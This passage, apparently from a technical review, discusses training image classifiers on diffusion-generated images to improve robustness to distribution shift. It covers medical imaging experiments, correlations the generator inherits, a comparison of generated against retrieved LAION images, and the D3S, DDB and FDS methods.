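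Two features of the Australian test favored the method. The sex that was rare in training was over-represented there, so part of the shift was the kind that balancing is meant to correct. The generator had also trained on Australian images, without their diagnoses. A developer can do the same for a clinic that supplies images in advance, but the result is weaker evidence that the method would work at a clinic whose images were not available for training. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* gives another reason for caution, because removing demographic shortcuts in its experiments made classifiers fairer on familiar data, but the improvement did not carry over to shifted data.

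### Possible reasons for the improvement

Ktena and colleagues examined what the classifiers had learned by measuring how much the features of skin images differed between datasets. They used maximum mean discrepancy, the measure from the batch tests. With generated images, the difference was 18.6% smaller on average than with ordinary augmentation, and they concluded that the classifier relied less on where an image came from. But RandAugment brought the features of every pair of datasets even closer without raising sensitivity on the Australian images, so similar features cannot fully explain why generated images helped.

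Another hypothesis is that generated images show clearer, more typical examples of a disease. Experts had labeled only five of the more than 15,000 training images as melanoma with high confidence, while a generator can produce as many examples as the developer wants. Three dermatologists each examined 488 generated images and judged half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time. For real images of the same conditions, dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' diagnosis 54% of the time.

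The comparison suggests that the usable images show the intended diseases. It does not establish whether the unusable half helped or harmed the classifier. Real photographs can also be impossible to diagnose, for instance if they show the wrong part of the body.

### Gaps and links that the generator inherits

A diffusion model learns the correlations in its training data. In CheXpert, about half of the patients with a collapsed lung, lung consolidation or edema also have fluid around the lungs. Ktena and colleagues gave the generator the label combinations of real patients, so the generated X-rays repeated this pattern. In ChestX-ray14, most pairs of conditions occur together much less often. A developer could request the conditions separately, but the generator might have had few training examples of one without the other.

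The same problem affects the rare groups that the method is meant to help, because a model trained on very few examples may reproduce them instead of generating new ones. The skin dataset contained fewer than 50 images of melanoma, and Ktena and colleagues list memorization of rare conditions as an unsolved problem. They also warn that a generator may produce only part of a group's variation, or may depict a condition incorrectly, which could train the classifier to make confident mistakes. They recommend using generated data to complement the collection of more real data, and doing the final evaluation on real images.

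General-purpose generators have unintended correlations of their own. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) gives the example of prompting Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate with utensils". Almost all of the resulting plates are empty, whereas ImageNet's plates usually hold food. Adding these images to a classifier's training data to cover utensils would therefore also add many empty plates.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) argues that strictly imitating the training distribution is harmful under shift, because the generator learns correlations that fail in other environments. It proposes adding a reward that steers each denoising step along features meant to stay valid across environments. The medical experiments suggest that a generator that imitates its training data can still be useful, at least when the developer changes how often each group appears. Steering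 could help with correlations that the developer has not labeled, but only if the chosen features are stable.

### Retrieving the generator's own training images

Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images from the web. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, asked whether the model's output adds anything a developer could not get by searching LAION-2B. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that this output cannot contain more information about LAION-2B than LAION-2B itself does.

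They improved a pretrained CLIP encoder for five recognition tasks using either generated or retrieved images. For the generated set, a language model wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion turned them into images. For the retrieved set, they searched LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or for images and captions close to it in CLIP's feature space. From each set they kept the 30% of images that best matched their class, and they removed retrieved images that duplicated test images.

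A linear layer on the original encoder's features identified aircraft models with 64.9% accuracy. Training the encoder on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, and training it on the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on every task. Generated images sometimes lowered accuracy on ImageNet, cars and flowers. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to blur and similar artifacts in the generated images and partly to wrong details, which matter when two aircraft differ only in small features.

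These were standard test sets rather than shifted ones, so the comparison does not measure robustness. It does show that a gain over no extra data is weak evidence for a generator, since adding well-chosen real images might have helped more. In contrast, the X-ray classifier did better when trained on generated images than when trained on the real images the generator learned from. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information in the generated images, because a network trained on finite data may still learn more useful features from them than from the real images.

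Retrieval also requires an accessible collection that contains suitable images. Hospital images may be private, and a company may not release its generator's training set. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Stable Diffusion, after further training on real medical images, produced better training data than medical images found in LAION. For general-purpose models, they suggest generating combinations that the original collection lacks.

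### New backgrounds for familiar objects

*Invariant Learning via Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes an earlier dataset, D3S, of 120,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion. For each image, the researchers pasted an object onto a background, then gave Stable Diffusion the collage as a guide, along with a text prompt, to turn it into a more natural picture. The object and background in every image therefore have known labels, and the developer decides which pairs occur.

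With labels for both object and background, a network can learn separate features for each. A training penalty discourages each set of features from carrying information about the other label.

The separation was incomplete. The object features still predicted which of ten kinds of background an image had with 45.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier trained on these features could therefore rely partly on the background.

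Newer methods try to generate more useful images. *DDB* (Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) uses text-to-image diffusion models to balance training sets that contain spurious correlations. *FDS Feedback Guided Domain Synthesis with Multi Source Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) trains one diffusion model on several source domains, such as photographs and drawings, and mixes these domains to create new ones. It then adds generated images that are hard to classify for a model trained on the original data, and reports the best results so far on several benchmarks with unseen domains.

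Selecting difficult images is nearly the opposite of what Geng and colleagues did when they kept the images that most clearly matched their class. A difficult image may help the classifier learn something new, but it may also be difficult because the generator made an image that doesn't match its label. Distinguishing between these cases in medical images can require an expert.
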